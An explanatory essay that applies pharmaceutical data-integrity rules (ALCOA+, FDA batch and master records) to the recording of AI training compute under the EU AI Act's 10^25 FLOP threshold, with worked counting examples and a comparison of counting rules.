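# Pharmaceutical data-integrity rules as a model for AI training records

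## Drug manufacturing records and claims about training compute

Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules that drug makers follow when they make, test and pack medicines, and many of them concern records. Patients cannot tell whether a tablet holds the right dose of the right substance. Laboratory tests can show this, but most of them destroy the tablet, so a manufacturer tests only a few dozen from a batch that may contain a million. To show that the rest are sound, it relies on documents that record what went into the blender, who weighed it, how long the machine ran and what went wrong. The manufacturer writes those documents itself and has a financial interest in their contents. Regulators have spent decades working out what makes such records believable, a subject they call data integrity.

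AI regulators now have a similar problem. Some legal duties depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, but an outsider cannot work that out with any precision from the finished model, which is a file of numbers. The evidence is in the developer's own logs and saved files. Compute attribution means using such material to establish which computation belongs to a given released model, and how much there was.

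No published proposal appears to apply the drug rules to claims about training compute. Any view on what would transfer is therefore an untested inference from the text of those rules.

### From powder to released batch

A tablet usually starts as several powders: the active substance, a filler, a binder to hold the grains together, and a lubricant to keep the tablets from sticking to the press. Operators weigh and blend the powders, often wet and dry the mixture to form granules that flow evenly, and press it into tablets. The quantity made in one such cycle is called a batch and has its own number.

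In drug manufacturing, the master production record sets out the approved ingredients, quantities, equipment, steps and limits for a product before anyone makes a batch. The batch record documents how one particular batch was made. If the master record calls for 1.2 kg of lubricant and three minutes of blending, the operator enters in the batch record the weight she actually added, the lot number on the drum, and when the blender started and stopped. She then signs the entry, as does a colleague who checked the step.

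While the press runs, operators pull tablets and weigh them. The laboratory tests samples for the amount of active substance and how fast the tablets dissolve. Then the file goes to the quality unit, a group separate from production, which approves or rejects the batch. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's question-and-answer document *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the quality unit should see even the test results that the laboratory threw out for good reason, along with the investigation that justified doing so.

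In the US, the binding minimum rules for drug manufacturing are called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). They get their legal force from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which counts a drug as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it do not conform to CGMP. A tablet can have no chemical defects and still be illegal to sell because nobody can show how the firm made it. A compute rule on the same pattern would make an inadequate training record a breach in itself, so the regulator would not have to prove how much compute the developer actually used.

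### Training runs, checkpoints and FLOP

A large AI model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values. The training software feeds the model a portion of text, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, on thousands of chips at once. A training run is one such job, whether it runs continuously or is stopped and resumed.

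Chips fail often enough at that scale that the software saves the model's parameters at intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and it usually includes the optimiser state, the running statistics needed to resume training where it stopped. A team can also copy a checkpoint and train the copy on computer code or medical text, average its parameters with those of another model (a merge), or use it to generate training data for a successor. A released model's lineage is the chain of runs, checkpoints, merges and generated data that led to it. Tablet manufacturing has no close equivalent, because a half-finished batch can't be duplicated and turned into two new products.

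The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the number of FLOP that count towards a model under a stated rule. One way to estimate it starts from GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator chip in use for one hour. Take a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about the rating of Nvidia's H100 at a precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume a utilisation of 40%, meaning that training achieves 40% of that peak. The chip then performs

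10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour.

At that rate 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission. Unless it can rebut the presumption, it must also evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties require money and staff time, and they invite scrutiny. A developer whose model is near the threshold could therefore benefit considerably from reporting a somewhat lower total, though one far above it would gain little.

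A developer can under-report training compute without making a false entry. Suppose it spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on a first run, resumes from the last checkpoint for another 2 × 10^24 and then, months later and under a different project name, spends 2 × 10^24 more. If all three runs count under the applicable rule, the released model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer records the first two runs accurately but leaves out the third, the total on file is 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

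### Which drug texts bind and which advise

US law on drug records is mainly in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 210 is general, Part 211 covers finished pharmaceuticals and contains most of the record-keeping rules, and Part 212 covers the short-lived radioactive drugs used in PET scans. Part 11 sets the conditions for using electronic records and signatures in place of paper records and handwritten signatures. All four parts bind manufacturers, although the FDA noted in 2018 that it was still re-examining how Part 11 should apply.

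The 2018 questions and answers do not bind anyone, including FDA. FDA issued them after its inspectors had found more lapses in data integrity, and a firm may take another approach if it satisfies the regulations. The document uses "must" for regulatory requirements and "should" for advice. A manufacturer *must* ensure that only authorised staff can change computerised production records, because § 211.68(b) requires it. It *should* give the system administrator's powers to someone independent of the people responsible for the content of the records. A reader concerned with training logs might well consider this advice more important than the requirement.

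*The Evolution of ALCOA*, an article on a pharmaceutical quality blog, lists similar guidance from the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2018); the World Health Organization (2016, revised in 2021); and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, or PIC/S (2021), through which national inspectorates align their methods. These texts overlap heavily but differ in their definitions, and companies selling in several markets have had to reconcile them.

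Europe has recently turned part of its guidance on drug manufacturing into law. Its guide to good manufacturing practice uses "should" throughout. According to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*, makers of veterinary medicines have been subject since 16 July 2026 to a directly applicable regulation that uses "shall" and includes annexes on subjects such as computerised systems and data integrity. Makers of human medicines still work from the guide.

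### ALCOA and the four additions

ALCOA, the best-known summary of what makes a record trustworthy, stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Stan Woollen, then in FDA's Office of Enforcement, coined the acronym in the early 1990s while training inspectors of laboratories that do safety studies, to help them judge data quality. By his own account, quoted in *The Evolution of ALCOA*, the five elements were already in the regulations, and he only arranged them so that people would remember them. The name was a play on the aluminium company, and Woollen (2010) noted in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA* that a Google search for the term still led almost entirely to aluminium.

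The European Medicines Agency (EMA) added four more in a 2010 paper on electronic data in clinical trials: complete, consistent, enduring and available. Together, the nine are called ALCOA+. The training examples in the table are extrapolated from the drug examples, and no regulator has adopted them. The scheduler in these examples is the software that assigns chips to jobs.

| Attribute | The test | Drug example | Training example |
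|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who did the work, and when | The operator who weighed the active substance signs in her own name | The job log names the engineer who launched the run, from an account nobody else uses |
| Legible | A later reader can make out the entry and understand it | A correction leaves the old figure readable under the line | The log gives units: "512" alone could mean chips, servers or text samples |
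| Contemporaneous | The entry dates from the moment of the work | The operator writes down the blending time as the blender stops, not at the end of the shift | The software logs steps and chip numbers while the run proceeds |
| Original | The record is the first capture, or a copy that preserves its content, meaning and metadata | The laboratory keeps the balance's own printout | The developer keeps the scheduler's raw log as well as the spreadsheet that sums it up |
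| Accurate | The entry matches what happened | The weight in the record is the weight a calibrated balance showed | The chips in the log are the chips that worked on the run, and the utilisation figure comes from measurement |
| Complete | Nothing is missing, failures and repeats included | A failing test result stays in the file next to the repeat | Crashed runs and abandoned branches stay in the file next to the successful one |
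| Consistent | Entries agree with one another in order, dates and units | Drying starts after wetting, and the dryer's clock agrees with the batch record | Checkpoint times follow the order of training steps and match the scheduler's log |
| Enduring | The record lasts for the whole retention period | Analysts write in bound notebooks, not on loose sheets | Logs sit on storage that a routine clean-up script cannot wipe |
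| Available | Someone entitled to see the record can get it and use it | An inspector asks for the test files on an old batch and the laboratory can open them | An auditor asks for a checkpoint from last year and the developer can still load it |

Software meets several of the nine attributes almost automatically. A training program writes its log as it runs, whereas an operator in a drug plant may fill in the blending time an hour late. Accuracy and completeness are harder because a reader can't judge them from the file alone, as they can its legibility or whether its dates agree. The developer that leaves a third run out of its total produces a file that could meet seven or eight of the attributes but is incomplete, and nothing in the file shows the omission. The drug examples suggest numbering runs before they start as a partial remedy, so that a missing run leaves a visible gap. FDA praises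 bound, page-numbered notebooks for the same reason.

The blog article describes FDA as slow to accept the European additions and as referring to them only implicitly. That is fair for the acronym, which still has five letters in FDA's version, but the difference in substance looks small. The 2018 text defines data integrity as the "completeness, consistency, and accuracy" of data, which covers two of the four additions. It also cites existing Part 211 rules on secure backup, retention and access for inspectors, which cover much of the other two.

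EMA added a tenth attribute, traceable, in a 2023 guideline on computerised systems in clinical trials, and the expanded list is called ALCOA++. Critics thought the word redundant. *The Evolution of ALCOA* quotes R.D. McDowall, who granted that many would find traceability implicit in the earlier list but preferred regulators to be explicit. There is a practical case for this in training records, because each run's records could have the first nine attributes and still leave an outsider unable to trace the lineage from one checkpoint to the next.

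### Where the European revision stands

In July 2025 the European Commission published drafts of three parts of the EU guide, summarised in its *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The new Chapter 4, on documentation, makes risk management central to data governance and covers text, images, video and audio. The revised Annex 11, on computerised systems, tightens the rules on audit trails (secure, time-stamped logs of every change to a record), electronic signatures, security and the oversight of outside service providers. The oversight rules would matter to AI developers who rent their chips from a cloud company, because the company then holds part of the original record. A new Annex 22 covers AI that drug makers use in manufacturing, but it has no bearing on how much computation went into a model.

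None of the three drafts (Chapter 4, Annex 11 and Annex 22) was final or in force by late November 2026, and Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described them as works in progress on 25 November. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and Annex 22 alone drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from an April 2026 conference that the inspectors had finished with the comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22, but that some 2,900 on Annex 11 still awaited detailed review. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending all three final texts to the Commission in the fourth quarter of 2026. The Commission must then adopt and publish them before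 they can apply. Until then, manufacturers of human medicines in the EU work under the 2011 versions of Chapter 4 and Annex 11. The draft Chapter 4 defines all ten ALCOA++ attributes, and these definitions may well become the reference text, but the draft is not binding and its wording could still change.

### Who is deceiving whom

Many drug controls are aimed at employees who deceive the firm, such as an analyst who reruns a failing sample until it passes, and they assume that someone more senior wants accurate records. FDA recommends separate logins for every user, numbered blank forms so that a second version leaves a gap in the sequence, anonymous reporting channels, and removing those responsible for violations from positions where they can influence the data. It also asks executives to build a culture in which staff report problems promptly.

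A compute regulator must also consider a firm whose executives want to deceive it by keeping reported training compute below 10^25 operations. The quality unit and the system administrator both answer to those executives, even if the administrator is independent of the training team. Drug regulators have dealt with firms like this too, and FDA has the power to examine the records itself. But a drug inspector who distrusts a file can also buy a bottle of the tablets and test what is in it, whereas a compute regulator has no comparable test of a released model to check how much compute was used to train it.

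The internal controls would probably keep some value even then. If separate people launch the runs, administer the logs and review the totals, the firm can hide a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP only if all of them cooperate or stay silent, and any one of them may later talk. The protection depends on how many people the firm would need to involve, which could be quite few for a single run under another project's name.

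## Deciding which computation the record must cover

A reviewer can check a batch record for tablets against the master production record. If the master record calls for four powders and the batch record shows three weighings, something is missing. A training record can't be checked for completeness in this way until somebody decides which computation counts towards a model. In the earlier example, the developer left a third run out of its total, and its file was incomplete only because the applicable rule counted that run.

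The AI Act gives little detail on which computation counts. Its threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that this covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. It lists pre-training (the long first phase, usually on trillions of words), fine-tuning (later and shorter training for particular skills) and synthetic data generation (producing material with one model for another to train on). Most of the detail is in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

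### What the Commission counts

Providers should generally account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes all compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Later training by the provider or on its behalf counts toward the same model, even after release.

If a model trains on synthetic data that the public cannot access, the provider should also count the forward passes that produced the data. A forward pass is one run of an input through a model to get an output. The count includes passes for data that the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the passes for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten.

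When a developer merges two models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, the compute used to make the originals counts towards the new model's total.

Providers may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses);
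- work that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research into more efficient training, or experiments in data generation that fail and whose results the developer discards;
- the training of parent models in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another's output;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers during training;
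- the recomputation of activations, which are intermediate results that the software deletes to save memory and calculates again when it needs them.

Some of these boundaries will be hard to apply. Rejected samples count, but a failed experiment in generating samples does not. Suppose a developer generates four batches of text, tries out each one, and trains the final model on the best. The developer could describe this as a selection from four batches, so that all four count, or as three failed experiments and a success, so that only one counts. The generation logs would look the same either way, so an auditor would probably need a statement of the batches' purpose written before the work started. Drug makers already write something like that when they approve a master production record.

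The exclusion for public data looks even easier to exploit. Read literally, it means a developer could exclude the computation used to generate a dataset from its total by publishing the dataset. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this for data published a week before the model's release. The record would at least need to show when the data became public.

The same annex also has a narrower definition of "training compute" for models without systemic risk, which counts only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. The provider must use the broader cumulative count to determine whether a model has crossed the systemic-risk threshold. One model can therefore have two correct totals, and a developer that copies the smaller one into its threshold assessment makes an error that is easy to miss because the figure is accurate under the narrower definition.

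The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it expects the list of exclusions to change with the technology. It does not appear to have changed the counting rules so far. As of 1 May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the original text. The AI Office has since published answers to companies' questions, some about compute thresholds, and the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no new counting rule.

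### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may choose how to estimate the figure. The hardware-based method puts the earlier GPU-hour calculation into a general formula:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of GPUs or other chips, L the time they were in use (in seconds), H the peak theoretical performance of one chip (in FLOP per second) and U the average utilisation over that time. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, that gives

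200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture-based method starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. A token is a word or part of a word, and a text used five times in training counts five times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains the 6. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, for a total of 6.

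The approximation suits large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those active parameters in the formula. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

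The hardware formula is just as simple, but two of its inputs are easy to get wrong. One is H, which depends on the number format. Halving the length of the format, say from 16 bits to 8, typically doubles the number of operations a chip performs per second, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. If a record gives the chip model but not the format, H could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

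Utilisation, U, is harder to interpret because developers can measure it in more than one way. If the figure includes recomputed activations, the estimate will too, although the provider may leave them out. Recomputing every activation amounts to one extra forward pass, or 2 · P · D on top of 6 · P · D, which would raise the estimate by a third. Developers would have to note in the run record whether the utilisation figure includes recomputed activations.

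The methods also differ in whether they can separate one kind of computation from another. A hardware estimate covers all the work done on a set of chips, whatever the technique, but it cannot show how much of that work belonged to an excluded category. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators against excluding particular techniques from the count. The architecture-based method lets a developer assign each operation to its purpose, but the developer must then disclose parameter counts and dataset sizes, which many developers treat as trade secrets.

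Across 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the study found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It proposes requiring both estimates and taking their mean, but the main text uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean. The choice could decide a close case. For example, estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it.

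The Commission asks for one figure that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported value, along with the method, assumptions and uncertainties. It does not require providers to use both methods, although a regulator could use a second estimate to catch a false report.

### A lineage close to the threshold

An invented lineage shows how much depends on the rule. A developer pre-trains a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens:

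6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

A second model, the generator, also has 10^11 parameters and writes 4 × 10^12 tokens of synthetic text, which the developer does not publish. Writing needs only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 = 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer keeps the best quarter of this text, 10^12 tokens, and trains the first model on it. This stage, called post-training because it follows pre-training, uses 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

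Under the Commission's rule, the total is (9.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) × 10^24 = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption of systemic risk applies. If the developer counts only the quarter of the synthetic tokens that it kept, the generator's share falls from 0.8 × 10^24 to 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total falls to 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

Every run in that lower total is real and every figure in it may be accurate, but the total wrongly leaves out rejected text. An engineer could easily make this mistake in good faith, because the training job never reads that text. If the file gives only the number of synthetic tokens in the training set, reviewers cannot see that another 3 × 10^12 were generated and rejected.

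The two totals differ by 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6% of the correct figure. The permitted margin on a report of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP is 2.9 × 10^24, nearly five times that difference, so the true value could be anywhere from 6.9 × 10^24 to 12.7 × 10^24.

The margin allows for imprecise measurement of the right quantity, so it does not excuse the omission. A developer that knows it generated 4 × 10^12 tokens can hardly claim that its best judgement was 10^12. But a regulator that sees only the total cannot distinguish this developer from one that counted everything and slightly underestimated its utilisation. With the chip and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the pre-training run takes 6.25 million GPU-hours. If utilisation was really 45%, the same GPU-hours amount to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, so pre-training alone would exceed the threshold, and the five-point difference would change the total by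 more than the computation used to generate all the tokens.

Rounding adds to the uncertainty. The Commission wants the amount of computation in a notification stated to two significant figures, so 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which looks identical to the threshold.

The counting rule also affects when a developer must notify the Commission. Providers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. A developer that had planned the whole lineage would have to notify before or soon after pre-training began. One that had planned only the pre-training would start with an estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 and have to keep monitoring its total. That total would reach 9.8 × 10^24 once the synthetic text was generated, and would cross the threshold a third of the way through post-training.

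A company that modifies another developer's model may also have to rely on that developer's figure for training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifying company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

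### Narrower and broader rules

Erben and colleagues would exclude the generator from the total. They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate the second condition with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing one move by self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of this computation. They count the self-play because the value of the positions for training depended on the program's skill at that moment, and they would be much less useful to another model.

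The study treats ordinary synthetic text differently because a developer can store it and use it to train other models, which makes it more like a dataset than a part of training. The experts also point out that an auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. They add that a developer should not face a higher compute count for generating data in-house than for buying it. Rejection rates are another concern, because if one developer keeps the best of 10 answers and another keeps the best of 100, similar training examples take very different amounts of computation to produce.

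This last objection seems weak where the developer runs the generator itself, because the developer can log how many tokens the generator wrote and doesn't need a figure for compute per surviving example. The difficulty remains for purchased data, since the seller may not disclose how much it discarded. In any case, the study acknowledges that recital 111 of the Act explicitly lists synthetic data generation. Given that wording, the Commission could hardly have adopted the exclusion.

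The study and the Commission are closer on discarded branches. The study treats failed experiments as contributions to the field's general knowledge, much like published research, and the Commission leaves out work that helps only through lessons learnt by humans. They disagree again about models built from existing parameters. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, the Commission's text indicates a total of at least 10^26. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10^25, reasoning that such a combination mostly draws on capabilities its parts already have. They admit that developers could hide compute this way and suggest that regulators reconsider if anyone does.

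The study would also let a provider leave its smaller operations unitemised if it certifies that together they make up less than 20% of training compute, though the authority could still ask for details. This is sensible if the purpose is to identify models of roughly the right size, since the estimates are often no more precise than that. But in the invented lineage, everything apart from pre-training comes to 13% of the Commission's total, and that 13% includes the items that determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

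The Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI developers, favours counting only end-to-end training, excluding recomputation and discarded branches. Its *Issue Brief* treats training compute as a useful stopgap until better ways of measuring capability mature. The Forum presumably prefers a narrow count because companies measure their main training runs in similar ways but organise their experiments very differently. A narrow count also gives the Forum's members lower totals, which is a reason to examine the rule closely but does not make it wrong.

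Critics of these exclusions want developers to count everything upstream of a release, including generators, parent models and abandoned branches. They argue that narrow rules let developers keep large parts of their work from regulators. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computation, estimates that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning, which regulators often don't count. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also from Epoch AI, describes the final run as the last step after experiments at various scales, data generation and the training of models that nobody releases.

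The rules give totals that differ by a factor of two when applied to the same lineage. The last row assumes that pre-training the generator took as much computation as pre-training the released model.

| Counting rule | What enters the sum | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Pre-training, post-training, all synthetic tokens | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same rule, misapplied | Pre-training, post-training, only the synthetic tokens kept | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
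| The same rule, if the synthetic text were public | Pre-training, post-training | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Pre-training, post-training | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum (apparent result) | Pre-training, post-training | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Everything upstream | All the Commission counts, plus the generator's own training | 1.94 × 10^25, before any failed branches | Yes |

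The broadest rule also has drawbacks. If five models train on text from one generator, each model's total includes the generator's 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer with many failed experiments could also cross the threshold while a more efficient rival stays below it with a stronger model. If the threshold is supposed to indicate capability, the Commission's middle course seems easier to defend than either extreme. Its exception for public data is hard to reconcile with that purpose, though, because publishing a dataset does not make the model trained on it less capable.

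Under the broad rule, though, nobody has to decide what a job was for, which is a clear advantage for record-keeping. Under the Commission's rule, whether a run counts can depend on the purpose the developer states for it. A team could label a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP "exploratory research" and so remove it from the total. Even an honest label may become wrong. If another team resumes training from that run's checkpoint six months later, the compute used to produce the checkpoint counts towards the new model. The developer can correct its total only if it also kept a record of the runs it did not count.

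For synthetic data, the record would need the generator's identity and number of active parameters, how many tokens it generated, how many of those the developer kept, and the date of any publication. With these entries, an auditor could recalculate the generator's share under every rule in the table except the broadest, which would also require the generator's own training record.

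## Building a training run record on the model of a batch record

A lineage total such as 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP is a sum over separate runs, so it can be no more reliable than the records of those runs. Drug makers assemble their equivalent of a training run record from several kinds of document. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the continuously updated online text of Part 211, has rules on six: the master record, the batch record, the addition of components, yield, equipment logs and label counts. The practice of numbering blank forms comes from FDA's guidance. The training counterparts are again inferences.

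### The master record as a run plan

Under § 211.186, one person prepares and signs the master production record and another checks and signs it. The record includes the ingredients, the instructions and the theoretical yield, which is the quantity the process should produce if nothing goes wrong.

The training counterpart would be an approved run plan with the configuration attached. The configuration is the file of settings that the training software reads at launch, including the number of parameters, the dataset and the number format. The plan would also state the purpose of the run and the FLOP and GPU-hours it should take. Developers must already be doing much of this work, because training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the Commission's guidelines as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds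 in new regulatory guidelines*.

Any gap in a master record is repeated in every batch record based on it. GMP News' *Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Design and Review* reports that Health Pharma USA's batch records lacked critical information on coating and blending. FDA told the company to write master records that capture every significant manufacturing step. A training plan is most likely to omit steps outside the main job, such as generating synthetic text. If the plan for the invented lineage began with pre-training and left out the generator, the run records could match the plan and still omit 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

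The FDA points out that a firm can show that its production software works as specified without showing that a given master record contains the right calculations. Similarly, a plan template that counts only the synthetic tokens the developer keeps would give a wrong total every time, even if the software worked as specified.

### Runs that happen once and change halfway

The stated purpose of § 211.186 is "uniformity from batch to batch". A manufacturer may use one master record for hundreds of batches, and the record's limits reflect that experience. A frontier pre-training run, however, may happen only once. During the run, engineers may lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), swap part of the data, add chips, or return to an earlier checkpoint because the error has suddenly jumped. This many departures from the instructions would suggest a serious problem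 in a tablet plant, but they are routine in training, and a reviewer could not finish investigating them all.

This is the most serious misfit between the two systems, but the drug rules offer a starting point. Under § 211.100, the quality unit approves changes to written procedures, and staff must record and justify any deviation. A training rule could require approval only for changes that affect the amount of compute. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change the FLOP total, so an engineer could log the change and continue without approval. Extending the run from 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^13 tokens raises its compute from 9.0 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold. That change should require a new version of the plan, approved before the model is trained on the extra tokens.

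Returning to an earlier checkpoint is harder to match to a drug rule. The closest, § 211.115, forbids a firm to reprocess a failed batch without the quality unit's approval. A training team can hardly leave 10,000 chips idle overnight while it waits for a signature. The plan could instead authorise returns in advance, up to some number of repeated steps, provided the team logs each return.

Even with these changes, the plan can't keep batches uniform as a master record does, because the run is not one of a series. Its main value would be to commit the developer to a stated purpose and a rough amount of compute before it knows how close the lineage total will come to the threshold. A developer could avoid this commitment by writing a vague plan, say for "between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP". The master record rule allows reasonable variations in the amount of a component only if the record justifies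 them, and requiring the plan to justify its compute range might help in the same way. Post-training probably fits the drug model better, since a team may put one model after another through nearly the same steps.

### The batch record as a run record

The batch record begins with a checked copy of the master record. PharmTech's *Frequently asked questions about batch records* explains that the lot number links the two.

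Like a batch record, a run record would begin with the version of the plan in force at launch. It should also include the configuration the software loaded, which may differ from the approved one. Four of the thirteen items that § 211.188(b) lists for a batch record concern packaging, labels and containers, and have no obvious use in training. Most of the others carry over with little change.

A training run has less clear boundaries than a batch, which is a physical quantity of powder. A workable rule might be that a job keeps its run number when it resumes after a stop, but a copied checkpoint that is trained separately gets a new number.

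### Adding components

Drug makers call adding materials to a batch "charge-in." Under § 211.101, staff who move a component into a new container mark it with the component's name, its receiving number, its weight and the batch it is for. A second person checks the container and confirms that the quality unit has released the material. One person then adds the material to the batch, and another verifies the addition. If automated equipment does the work, only one person needs to check it.

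In training, the materials are the data and any parent checkpoint. The natural identifier for each file is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash is more reliable than the label on a drum of powder, which may be wrong about the contents, because the software calculates the hash from the file it loads. But a hash doesn't show whether a file contains synthetic text or web pages, or how much compute went into making it, so the entry for synthetic text must also point to the generator's record.

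A stricter rule for checkpoints, modeled on the check that the quality unit has released a component, would forbid starting a run from a checkpoint whose own run record is incomplete. Under Section 211.184, the manufacturer also keeps an inventory of each component and reconciles the use of each lot, so that it can trace a bad drum of lubricant to every batch that contains it. A developer could keep a similar inventory of checkpoints, which would show when a team reused one from an "exploratory" run.

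Quantities would not help with checkpoints, though. A warehouse can weigh a drum to check how much material operators have taken, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original unchanged, so the list is complete only if the system records every copy.

### Yield and the equipment log

§ 211.103 requires the manufacturer to calculate the actual yield as a percentage of the theoretical yield at the end of each appropriate phase. If a batch should produce 1,000,000 tablets and produces 960,000, the yield is 96%. The master record sets both a minimum and a maximum, and a result outside either limit triggers an investigation. Too few tablets may mean a spill or theft, while too many may mean that material from another batch got in.

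A training run doesn't produce a countable quantity of anything, so the comparison has to use inputs instead, checking the GPU-hours the cluster logged against the GPU-hours the run should have needed. Both limits would still matter, because too many logged hours could mean that the chips also did other work, and too few could mean that some of the training took place on chips outside the log.

The equipment log works as a separate check because it is organized by machine instead of by batch. For each major piece of equipment, § 211.182 requires a chronological record of the date, time, product and lot number of every batch processed. § 211.188 requires the batch record to identify the equipment used. A manager who wants to hide a batch must therefore keep it out of both records, which leaves an unexplained gap in the equipment log.

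On a training cluster, the scheduler's log already serves this purpose by recording which job used which chips and when. Manufacturers don't need a separate log for equipment dedicated to one product if its batches follow in numerical order. That exception looks unsafe for training because a developer could easily do an extra run of the same model on a cluster reserved for it. The developer would also gain little by dropping the log, since software writes it anyway.

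### Counting labels and numbering forms

The rules control labels strictly because a correctly made tablet in a wrongly labelled bottle can injure someone. Section 211.125 requires manufacturers to reconcile the numbers of labels issued, used and returned. Suppose a packing line receives 50,000 labels, finishes 49,400 bottles and returns 500 labels, leaving 100 missing. The manufacturer must investigate if that discrepancy exceeds "narrow preset limits" based on its past operations.

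The same arithmetic suits GPU-hours, perhaps better than the yield calculation does. Every installed chip has 24 hours in a day, and the developer can assign each hour to a numbered run, maintenance or idle time. A new cluster, however, has no past operations from which to set narrow limits. The exemption for some labels when a machine inspects every bottle also fits compute poorly. It makes sense for labels because the harm comes from a wrong label on a bottle, which the inspection would find. A developer should have to reconcile GPU-hours however good its other checks are, because the missing hours are themselves the problem.

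FDA suggests a similar count for numbered blank forms after use. Spoiled or incomplete forms stay in the permanent record with a written reason for replacing them. According to PharmTech, a document control department issues the batch paperwork in most drug companies and must tie each record to an actual production run.

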